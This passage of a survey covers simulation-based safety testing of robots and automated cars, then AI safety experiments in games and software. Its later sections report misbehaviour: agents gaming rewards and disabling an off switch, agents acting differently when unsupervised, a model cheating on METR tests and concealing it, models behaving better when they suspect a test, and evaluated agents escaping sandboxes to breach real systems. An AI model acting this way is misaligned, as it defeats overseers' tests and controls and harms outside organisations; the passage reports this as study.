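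The researchers looked for unsafe behaviour by generating scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, so that the danger would depend on what the policy does. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those before the robot moves.

In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot had to close a laptop that had scissors lying on it, and it closed the lid on the scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

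These results show that generated video can be used to find real hazards without staging them first. But they are selected examples, and Google DeepMind does not report what share of the predicted hazards proved real or how many real hazards the search missed. The video model also makes errors with contact and small objects. In one case, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The researchers recommend combining many simulated tests with a few careful tests on hardware.

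### When success carries over and safety does not

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that a policy can keep its success rate on a real robot while its safety assumptions fail. A force limit may be wrong for the real object, the robot may have less room to recover than in simulation, or a safety system may intervene too late.

Suppose a robot arm moving at half a metre per second begins an emergency stop when a hand is five centimetres away. If the arm takes 0.05 seconds to respond in simulation, it travels 2.5 centimetres in that time and misses the hand, but if the real delay is 0.15 seconds, it travels 7.5 centimetres and hits it. The success rate in ordinary trials would not reveal the problem, because nobody's hand is in the way.

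In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), researchers trained a drone's policy in one simulator and tested it over 100 flights in another with more realistic dynamics. A measure of how well the drone kept to its intended speed changed by only 13%, but its average deepest intrusion into the space around obstacles rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. On a physical drone, a tenth of the test cases produced no intrusions. The researchers suggest making obstacles larger during training to provide a margin, which is sensible if the margin is at least as large as the largest real error.

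The most direct evidence comes from *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether three policies followed explicit safety rules, such as not knocking anything over, during household tasks. The tests covered 12 matched conditions, each with 30 attempts in simulation and 30 on a real arm.

| Measure | Correlation between simulation and robot |
|---|---|
| Completed the task | 0.91 |
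| Completed it without breaking a rule | 0.88 |
| Broke a rule | 0.09 |

The simulator predicted which policies would finish the task safely, but its violation rates were almost unrelated to the real ones. This may be partly because some simulated rates hardly varied. In the wider simulated tests, no policy broke a rule on the clutter tasks, which made up half of these conditions. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real violations while software judged the simulated ones.

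Violation rates can be misleading even within simulation, because a robot can avoid violations by doing nothing. Before further training, the policies that Peng and colleagues tested obeyed the rules in 78–83% of attempts, but in at least half of those safe attempts the arm never touched a relevant object.

The study also supports the reply to Kim and colleagues that a simulated failure is still a useful warning. One policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. Peng and colleagues report that the unsafe outcomes seen in simulation recur on the robot, but not at the same rate. An engineer who saw the simulated accident would have known what to look for on the robot, but not how often to expect it.

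The step-error bound helps explain why warnings from simulation are more reliable than reassurances. It limits the difference between the simulated and real rates, and a given difference matters much less when the rate is high. Suppose the bound guarantees only that the two rates are within 20 percentage points of each other over a whole attempt. If the arm hits a hand in 80% of simulated attempts at a task, it will do so in at least 60% of real ones. If it hits the hand in 0.01% of simulated attempts, the real rate could be anything from zero to just over 20%.

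Some warnings will be false, especially those from a video model, which can invent objects. If the model predicts that a failure will happen often, a few trials with a dummy hand will usually reveal a false alarm. When the simulator leaves out a hazard, engineers have no particular scene to rebuild, so they may not discover the hazard until the robot is at work.

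## Estimating rare failures: the evidence from automated driving

A policy that fails once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass a test of 30 trials. Developers of automated cars face an extreme version of this problem, because fatal crashes happen about once in 100 million miles. They have therefore developed simulation as safety evidence further than the rest of robotics has, and governments now have rules on when it is acceptable.

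### How much driving without a failure is enough

Suppose a robot arm handles 300 cups and breaks none. If its true breakage rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

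This is the rule of three. For the arm, the limit is 3/300, so its record is compatible with breaking one cup in 100.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars by treating each mile as a trial. They calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars were no worse than American drivers. The table gives their answer for deaths, along with answers for injuries and crashes calculated the same way from their figures.

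| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A single death over that distance would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

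Even a record with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock point out that measuring the rate gets harder as the cars improve, because safer cars have fewer failures to count.

The calculation also assumes that every mile is the same kind of trial. Miles on dry motorways are weak evidence of safety on icy side streets. If engineers replace the driving policy after 200 million miles, they need a reason to keep counting the old miles.

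Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries by test-driving alone before automated cars go on sale, and would need other methods. Simulation is an obvious candidate, but a simulator that faithfully imitates ordinary traffic has the same problem as road testing, because nearly all of its computing time goes to uneventful driving.

### Making danger common and then correcting for it

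Importance sampling gets round this. Engineers change the simulator so that dangerous situations come up far more often than in reality, and then give each crash a weight that undoes the change. If $x$ is one simulated trip, including everything the other road users do, the estimate from $n$ trips is

$$\hat P(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

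Here $p(x)$ is the probability of that trip in ordinary traffic and $q(x)$ is its probability in the altered simulator. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is two per million trips, so an ordinary simulation would need 50 million trips to produce 100 crashes. Now let the simulator produce a sharp cut-in on half of all trips. In 10,000 trips there will be about 5,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimate is

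$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 0.000002,$$

which is again two per million, from a 5,000th of the trips.

The method works only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every trip that could happen in ordinary traffic and end in a crash. If the altered simulator never produces a lorry shedding its load, crashes of that kind contribute nothing to the estimate, however many trips it runs. If $q(x)$ is above zero but far too small for such crashes, the estimate will usually be too low, and then jump when one turns up with a very large weight.

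### A real car among virtual traffic

In the example, the dangerous event was obvious. In real traffic, a crash can depend on what eight surrounding cars do over several seconds, and nobody can list the dangerous combinations by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to find them. It works as follows:

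1. Recorded human driving supplies the ordinary behaviour of the surrounding cars, and so the probabilities $p$.
2. At selected moments, the network makes one of those cars more likely to do something hostile, such as cutting in.
3. The simulator keeps track of how much the network has changed the probability of each manoeuvre. Multiplying these ratios over the trip gives its weight.
4. The network earns more reward the more precise the final estimate of the crash rate becomes.

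The network is thus a reinforcement learning agent whose task is to test another machine. Dangerous moments, which are the useful ones for training, are so rare in traffic that they get lost in the data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the network only on moments when a crash could soon happen. In one comparison, this discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the time steps made no progress.

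On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about one in 310 tests in the altered traffic, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, and so did the rates for different types of crash. The table shows how many tests the researchers needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
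|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The last two rows come from tests of a Lincoln saloon running the open-source driving program Autoware on two physical tracks in Michigan. Software added virtual cars to the real car's view of the road, and the car braked and swerved to avoid them. The 25 million and 21 million tests required are calculated figures, since nobody could run that many on a track.

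This setup replaces the simulated car with a real one, with real brakes, tyres and computer delays, and a crash hurts nobody. But it can't show how well the car's sensors would detect other vehicles on a real road, because none of the other vehicles in the tests were real. The tests varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, though Feng and colleagues say the method could be extended to weather, given enough data.

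### What the weights cannot correct

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they match, on average, what ordinary simulated traffic would give. The method produces these estimates about a thousand times faster than ordinary simulation would, but if the simulated traffic is wrong, the estimates will be wrong too.

The estimate in the example above depended directly on the assumption that sharp cut-ins happen on one trip in 10,000. If they really happen on one in 1,000, the true crash rate is 20 per million and the estimate is ten times too low. Running more trips will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number without revealing the error.

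The 2% is also an assumption, though a less visible one, because it depends on how the other drivers respond. When the automated car brakes for a cut-in, a simulated driver behind it may always stop in time, but a real driver looking at a phone may not. As with the step-error bound for robot arms, a discrepancy that barely affects an ordinary success rate can be much larger than a failure rate of a few per million.

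Feng and colleagues argue that their ordinary traffic can represent the real world because it comes entirely from recorded driving. That is a good reason to trust it for common manoeuvres, but the recordings contain far fewer examples of the strange behaviour that leads to crashes. The probabilities of that behaviour matter most for estimating crash rates, and they are the least certain.

The researchers' own experiments include a case where the testing went wrong. When they trained the network on data from its own latest behaviour instead of a fixed policy, the crash rate during training rose sharply, but the resulting test environment underestimated the car's crash rate. They could see the error because they had a reference figure from 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, which an engineer using the method to avoid those tests would not have.

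### Learning to drive without any human examples

Another approach uses no recordings. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a simulator called Gigaflow, built at Apple, in which a single neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Much like OpenAI Five, which also used the PPO algorithm, the network learned by interacting with copies of itself.

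The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

If every copy drove identically, the network would learn to expect other road users to be very predictable. Each road user therefore has its own randomly weighted rewards. Most drive sensibly, some tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Drivers cannot see one another's weights, so each has to be ready for all of these behaviours.

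The resulting policy beat the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In its own simulated world, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. That is three or four times the distance American drivers travel per reported crash, which is about 850,000 kilometres based on Kalra and Paddock's figures, but a simulated result does not establish that the policy is safer than a person on real roads.

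The simulated figure does not support that conclusion. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes it as the distance between collisions or departures from the road in a self-play evaluation, where the other road users were also copies of the policy. These copies had learned to drive in the same traffic, so they are probably much better at avoiding a collision with the policy than drivers that had not trained with it.

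The benchmarks give some idea of how much the other cars affect the collision rate. In Waymax, which replays short scenes from recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of them and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest happened because a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or because the scene began with a collision already under way. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so those five alone amount to at least one collision every 880 kilometres. This is not a real crash rate either, since the scenes are not a random sample of driving and the simulated cars in them behave oddly. But the same policy's collision rates in the two simulators differ by a factor of thousands.

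Like Gran Turismo Sophy, Gigaflow's policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers. The simulator adds some noise and hides some objects, but its count would not include a sensor system's failure to notice a pedestrian.

The result does show that a policy can learn to merge, give way and get out of traffic jams from simulated trial and error alone, and that these skills still work in other simulators where traffic behaves differently. That makes self-play a serious way to train a driver, but it doesn't show whether people could share a road with that driver. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges for using such policies in the real world, because a policy that maximises its reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people.

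*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results using different software, with the long-term aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The new policies did not perform as well as Gigaflow's. This suggests that the original result is not easy to repeat, but does not refute it, because the researchers had changed the training process in several ways.

### The record on real roads

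Some driverless cars have now driven far enough for researchers to count their crashes directly. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* a comparison of the company's cars with human drivers. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, the cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or death than the researchers estimated for human drivers in the same areas. That percentage is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, and the researchers were assessing their own company's cars. Still, unlike a simulated incident rate, the comparison is based on real collisions.

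The evidence on deaths alone remains thin. Waymo (2026) put its total in February at nearly 200 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, 200 million miles without a death would give an upper limit of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human figure of 1.09. So even with no deaths over that distance, Waymo could not have shown that its cars cause fewer deaths than the average American driver.

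The same announcement introduces the Waymo World Model, a learned model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and matching readings from the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers can request a scene in words, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or replay a recorded drive with the car taking a different route. Examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what the sensors on Waymo's car would have recorded there.

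Like the Veo videos of robot arms, these scenes are useful for finding failures. They are not enough to estimate a crash rate, because importance sampling requires $p(x)$, the true probability of each scene, and a text prompt asking for an elephant doesn't provide it. Researchers would have to estimate that probability from records of real traffic, which contain few such scenes.

Waymo says simulating such events creates a more rigorous safety benchmark. Its announcement includes no crash rate predicted by the model and no comparison of predicted and real behaviour, so outsiders cannot judge how accurate the model is. The good road record doesn't show that the model is accurate, since Waymo's cars have also had years of real driving and other testing. A stronger test would be for the company to publish the crash rate it expects in a new city before opening its service there, and the actual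 rate afterwards.

### When virtual tests count towards approval

Regulators have to decide about such evidence before a real-world record exists. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the UN's economic commission for Europe adopted the first global framework for automated driving on 24 June 2026. It has two parts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, as in the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 gives countries with other systems, such as the United States, a common text to build into national law. According to a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation takes effect on the date it specifies, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it.

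GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for the global regulation, which requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing and to keep monitoring the vehicles after release. Manufacturers must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not rely on explicit performance metrics. A manufacturer therefore can't get approval simply by reporting a simulated crash rate below an official limit.

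The manufacturer also has to show that its simulator deserves to be believed. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would make manufacturers document the scope of each simulation toolchain, meaning the simulator and the models and software used with it, and identify its limitations. The most detailed account comes from rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. Under the draft it describes, manufacturers must:

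- state the toolchain's assumptions and sources of uncertainty;
- document estimates of its numerical errors;
- review the results of validation tests and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results.

rFpro sells driving simulators, so it has an interest in presenting them as a legal necessity, but these demands fit the weaknesses described above. A toolchain that has been checked against real braking on dry roads has a scope, and icy roads lie outside it.

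According to a European Commission proposal of April 2026, authorities can also use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, if the tests fall within the scope and capability of the simulation toolchain.

The EU had already written similar requirements into its approval rules. Under the regulation on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk, on the grounds that automated driving is too complex for performance requirements and tests alone. The regulation sets out criteria for assessing manufacturers' validation results, especially those from virtual toolchains. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has a separate appendix on judging a toolchain's credibility.

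These rules oblige manufacturers to show their assumptions to an assessor, but an assumed frequency can still be wrong, and much depends on how closely the assessors look. Officials have not yet agreed how far virtual tests should be allowed to replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

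### Robots in homes and factories

The rule of three applies to any machine whose trials can be counted. Suppose a company wants to show that its household robot seriously injures someone less than once per million hours of work. It needs 3 million hours without such an injury, which would take 1,000 robots working eight hours a day just over a year. This is feasible only after the company has sold the robots, so the results can't inform its decision to start selling them.

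Some of these testing methods could also be used for robots. Engineers could let a real arm react to a virtual hand, much as the Lincoln reacted to virtual traffic, and train a network to move that hand in the most awkward way at the worst moment. Feng and colleagues suggest applying their approach to medical robots. The demands on credibility also apply to robot simulators. A robot maker can state what its simulator covers and explain where simulated and real results differ, whether or not a law requires it.

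The weights are much harder to obtain for household robots. Driving has a common unit of exposure, the mile, as well as large collections of recorded traffic and decades of police reports that show how often human drivers crash. Household robots have nothing comparable. To weight a simulated accident, an engineer needs to know how often a toddler reaches towards a moving gripper or how often a glass is wet, and those numbers vary from one home to the next. It isn't clear whether to measure exposure in hours, tasks or objects handled, and there is no human benchmark for how many injuries per hour of tidying would be acceptable.

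Rare failures are easier to estimate in a factory, where a robot that repeats one task in a fixed place can log every cycle and the owner can record how often people enter its area. Those records support an estimate for that workplace, but the estimate stops being reliable when the owner moves the robot or changes its task.

Cars and robot arms also differ in how much contact their simulators must model. A driving simulator can estimate how often crashes happen without modelling the crash itself, because a car is supposed to touch nothing except the road. A robot arm has to touch things to do its job, so its simulator must model contact accurately. Otherwise, it could wrongly predict what the gripper does next, even with perfect records of how often each situation arises in a kitchen.

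## Safety experiments in games and in software test environments

A game is often enough to study how a learning agent comes to behave dangerously. This is easier to study than how often a household robot will injure someone, which nobody can yet estimate.

### The boat that never finished the race

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score, which researchers had assumed would reflect how well it raced. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

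This is specification gaming, which means earning reward in a way that fits its literal definition and defeats its purpose. DeepMind (2020) traces the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if each extra reward has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is a number attached to each state, such as how far along the course the boat is. If $\gamma$ is 1, the extra rewards around any closed loop add up to zero, because the boat loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. The targets in CoastRunners paid out every time and never took anything back. The formula is no help, however, if the main reward is wrong too.

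OpenAI suggested having an agent learn from human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. It also considered having an agent infer a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that this could go wrong. If most racing games only slightly penalize leaving the road, the agent might conclude that leaving the road matters little even when the stakes are higher.

### Failures built on purpose

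OpenAI found the circling boat by accident, but *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents nine small worlds designed to produce particular failures. Each is a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. In several of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures how well it does what the designers actually want.

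In one world, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the worlds, reports the scores for two routes. Pushing the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, earns a visible reward of 45 points but a hidden score of only 35. A slightly longer route that leaves the box movable earns 43 on both. An agent that learns only from the visible reward will therefore push the box into the corner.

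Another world has an off switch. The short route takes eight steps and earns 42 points, but half the time the switch stops the agent halfway, and the agent then loses a point per step until the episode ends at step 100. The average return is therefore (42 − 100)/2, or −29. The agent can disable the switch by first stepping on a button, which adds four steps but guarantees 38 points.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN). A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, but only because the researchers had changed its code slightly to record the action the mechanism imposed instead of the one Rainbow had chosen. Both algorithms jammed the box. In a world where the reward depended on how many tomato plants looked watered, both learned to stand in a spot that made every plant look watered.

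In four of the worlds, the visible and hidden scores are the same. In one of them, a bridge over lava shifts by one cell after training. The agents' average returns there were −72.5 and −78.5, and some ran straight into the lava. Leike and colleagues consider such failures less worrying in the long run because they reduce the agent's reward, so better learning tends to correct them. However, better learning makes an agent more likely to jam the box, because doing so earns reward.

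The agent is judged by a score it cannot see, which may seem unfair. The researchers reply that real designers also leave things out of their rewards, and that they wanted to show what happens then. They agree that the failures were to be expected, since neither algorithm can guess what the designer wants but has left out of the reward. The worlds are more useful as a minimum check on new methods, because a method that gets the box stuck in such a simple grid is unlikely to be careful in a real kitchen. Passing is much weaker evidence, since, as the paper points out, a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

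### Counting the cost of learning

The gridworlds have no physics, and only one of them deals with safety during learning. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a larger set of tests for that problem. Simulated robots, including a car and a four-legged machine, must reach places, press buttons or push a box in a space full of obstacles, fragile objects and forbidden areas. The layout changes in every episode. Safety violations are measured separately from the reward, as in the constrained problems that researchers now use for real robots.

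In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared several algorithms on the 18 environments that contain hazards. The table gives the results for three of these algorithms as percentages of the result for ordinary PPO, which ignores costs.

| Algorithm | Reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Average cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
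| PPO | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 24 | 2.6 | 24.5 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 78.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 |

With the adjustable penalty, the finished policies came close to meeting the limit but lost three quarters of the reward. The last column counts every collision during training, so it matters most for a robot that learns on hardware. Even with the penalty, there were about a quarter as many collisions as with PPO. Constrained policy optimisation is designed to stay within limits throughout training, but it did much worse than the adjustable penalty, contrary to earlier results.

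The robots in Safety Gym are not modeled on any particular machine, and Ray and colleagues say the hazards are inspired by practical problems but do not simulate them exactly. Researchers can therefore use the results to rank algorithms, but not to predict how many objects a real robot would break.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The boat's reward was badly designed, but an agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a well-designed reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, the game built to test generalisation. The game rewards the agent for reaching the coin, which is exactly what the designers want, but in training the coin was always at the far right of the level.

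The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for something other than what earned the reward. Unlike the boat, such an agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

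A success rate can hide an agent's failure to pursue the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels reached the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent reached it in 55.50%. Most of the coins were on the way, and the paper suggests that the first agent's small advantage came from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent had learned to run to the wall or just to run right, instead of learning to get the coin. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions had learned to run right, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

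*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied whether an agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. It found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, and asking for help is difficult if the network does not detect what has changed.

More varied training helps, sometimes even when the added variety is small. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. But agents trained in a maze with the reward near one corner kept heading for that corner until the researchers spread the reward over a fairly large area.

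The remedy also works only if someone knows what to vary. If every cup in a robot arm's training scenes stands on a blue mat, the arm may learn to reach for the mat instead of the cup and still succeed in every one of those scenes.

### A person at the controls

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to stop an agent from making certain mistakes even once. Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a catastrophe, so they declared some events catastrophic: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. The method has three stages:

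1. A person watches a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours, replaces every catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent loses reward for having tried it.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker takes over, and training continues at full speed.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight eliminated catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and cut the death rate in Road Runner by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

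In Road Runner, the agent learned to exploit an error in an earlier Blocker. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than struggling with the second. After 16 million frames of trial and error, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner to be killed, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's training data, and the new version let through a twentieth as many deaths.

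Agents trained with a large penalty but no blocking never completely stopped causing catastrophes, even when the penalty was larger than any reward they could gain. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot. After it learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it saw few examples of it, and its probability of a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. A robot that keeps learning in a home could lose a safe habit in the same way.

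The main obstacle is the time people would have to spend watching, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four and a half hours. Collecting the examples takes longer if the agent is already safer. Later in training, the agent attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, and starting with an agent that safe would have taken about 110 days of watching.

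The study also used only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, and the researchers could slow the games down, which is impossible with physical events such as a cup falling.

### From possible to likely

Each of these experiments shows that a certain kind of failure can happen, and under what training. This is valuable because the researchers could then change the training and see whether the failure went away. None of the experiments gives a rate that applies anywhere else, because the researchers chose the conditions. Leike and colleagues set the mechanism to stop the agent half the time, and Langosco and colleagues decided where to put the coin. The figure of 114 out of 114 comes from agents trained on one game with one bias in its levels, so it can't be used to estimate how many robots have learned to reach for the mat.

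### Language models that cheat on tests

The agents in these experiments started with random networks and had no prior knowledge of races or tomatoes. Many agents from 2025 and 2026 are language models that write and run code, and they can often explain what a task's author wants. One might expect agents that understand a task's purpose not to game its specification.

Researchers have carried some of the old gridworld problems directly into software settings. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* pairs its five gridworlds with text versions set in office and software work, such as moving a database or handling support tickets. The agent receives a description of the situation but no hint of what makes an action dangerous.

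The clearest evidence that the behaviour persists comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
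|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. It cheated at the highest rate on record for a publicly tested model.

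As with the boat, a high score did not show that the system had done what the testers intended. But the boat had trained on CoastRunners itself, whereas METR's tasks were presumably new to Sol. If so, Sol brought a general tendency to cheat from its earlier training, which is harder to fix than a badly placed target. Sol also tried to hide its cheating, so it is unlikely to have cheated because it didn't know the rules.

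Like the game results, METR's finding is poor evidence of how common cheating is. A scored test offers something to exploit that many ordinary jobs do not. But METR was looking for cheating, and a customer who isn't looking for it might miss it.

### Tests that a model can recognise

One of the gridworlds tests whether an agent behaves the same way with and without a supervisor. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, and the agent can tell when. Taking a shortcut loses the agent 30 points, but only if the supervisor is present. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent.

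The observation includes this information in that world, but a language model has to infer it, for example from an oddly convenient temptation in the task. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under test, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

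Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 0.1% of those, but in 5% of the tests it takes for real work. The measured rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.1\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 1.08\%.$$

If the agent treats all its real work as real, the true rate is 5%, almost five times the 1.08% measured in the tests. More tests of the same kind would only make the 1.08% estimate more precise. An accidental error in a physics simulator, such as the wrong friction, can make a robot look either safer or less safe than it is. Here the error comes from the agent's response to being tested, and it makes the agent look safer than it is.

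The opposite mistake is also dangerous. A model that believes a real computer is part of an exercise may attack it because the exercise seems to require an attack.

### When the test is connected to the world

Training in simulation protects bystanders only if the agent's actions affect nothing outside the simulation. An Atari emulator meets this condition for practical purposes, because the agent's joystick actions only change a few numbers in the emulator's memory. Agents in physics simulators have exploited errors in the simulated physics, but the effects stayed within the program.

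Software test environments can differ from games in that the agent's tools are real. To test whether a language model can do a programmer's job, researchers give it a computer on which it can run programs, and sometimes a network connection. The task may be invented, but a command that works on a practice server also works on somebody else's. Only restrictions configured by people separate the two servers. People sometimes configure these restrictions wrongly, and a capable agent may get around them.

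In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which AI models undergoing evaluation or training reached outside systems. OpenAI's August technical report describes an incident in which agents under evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported in September that an agent in a training run had got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

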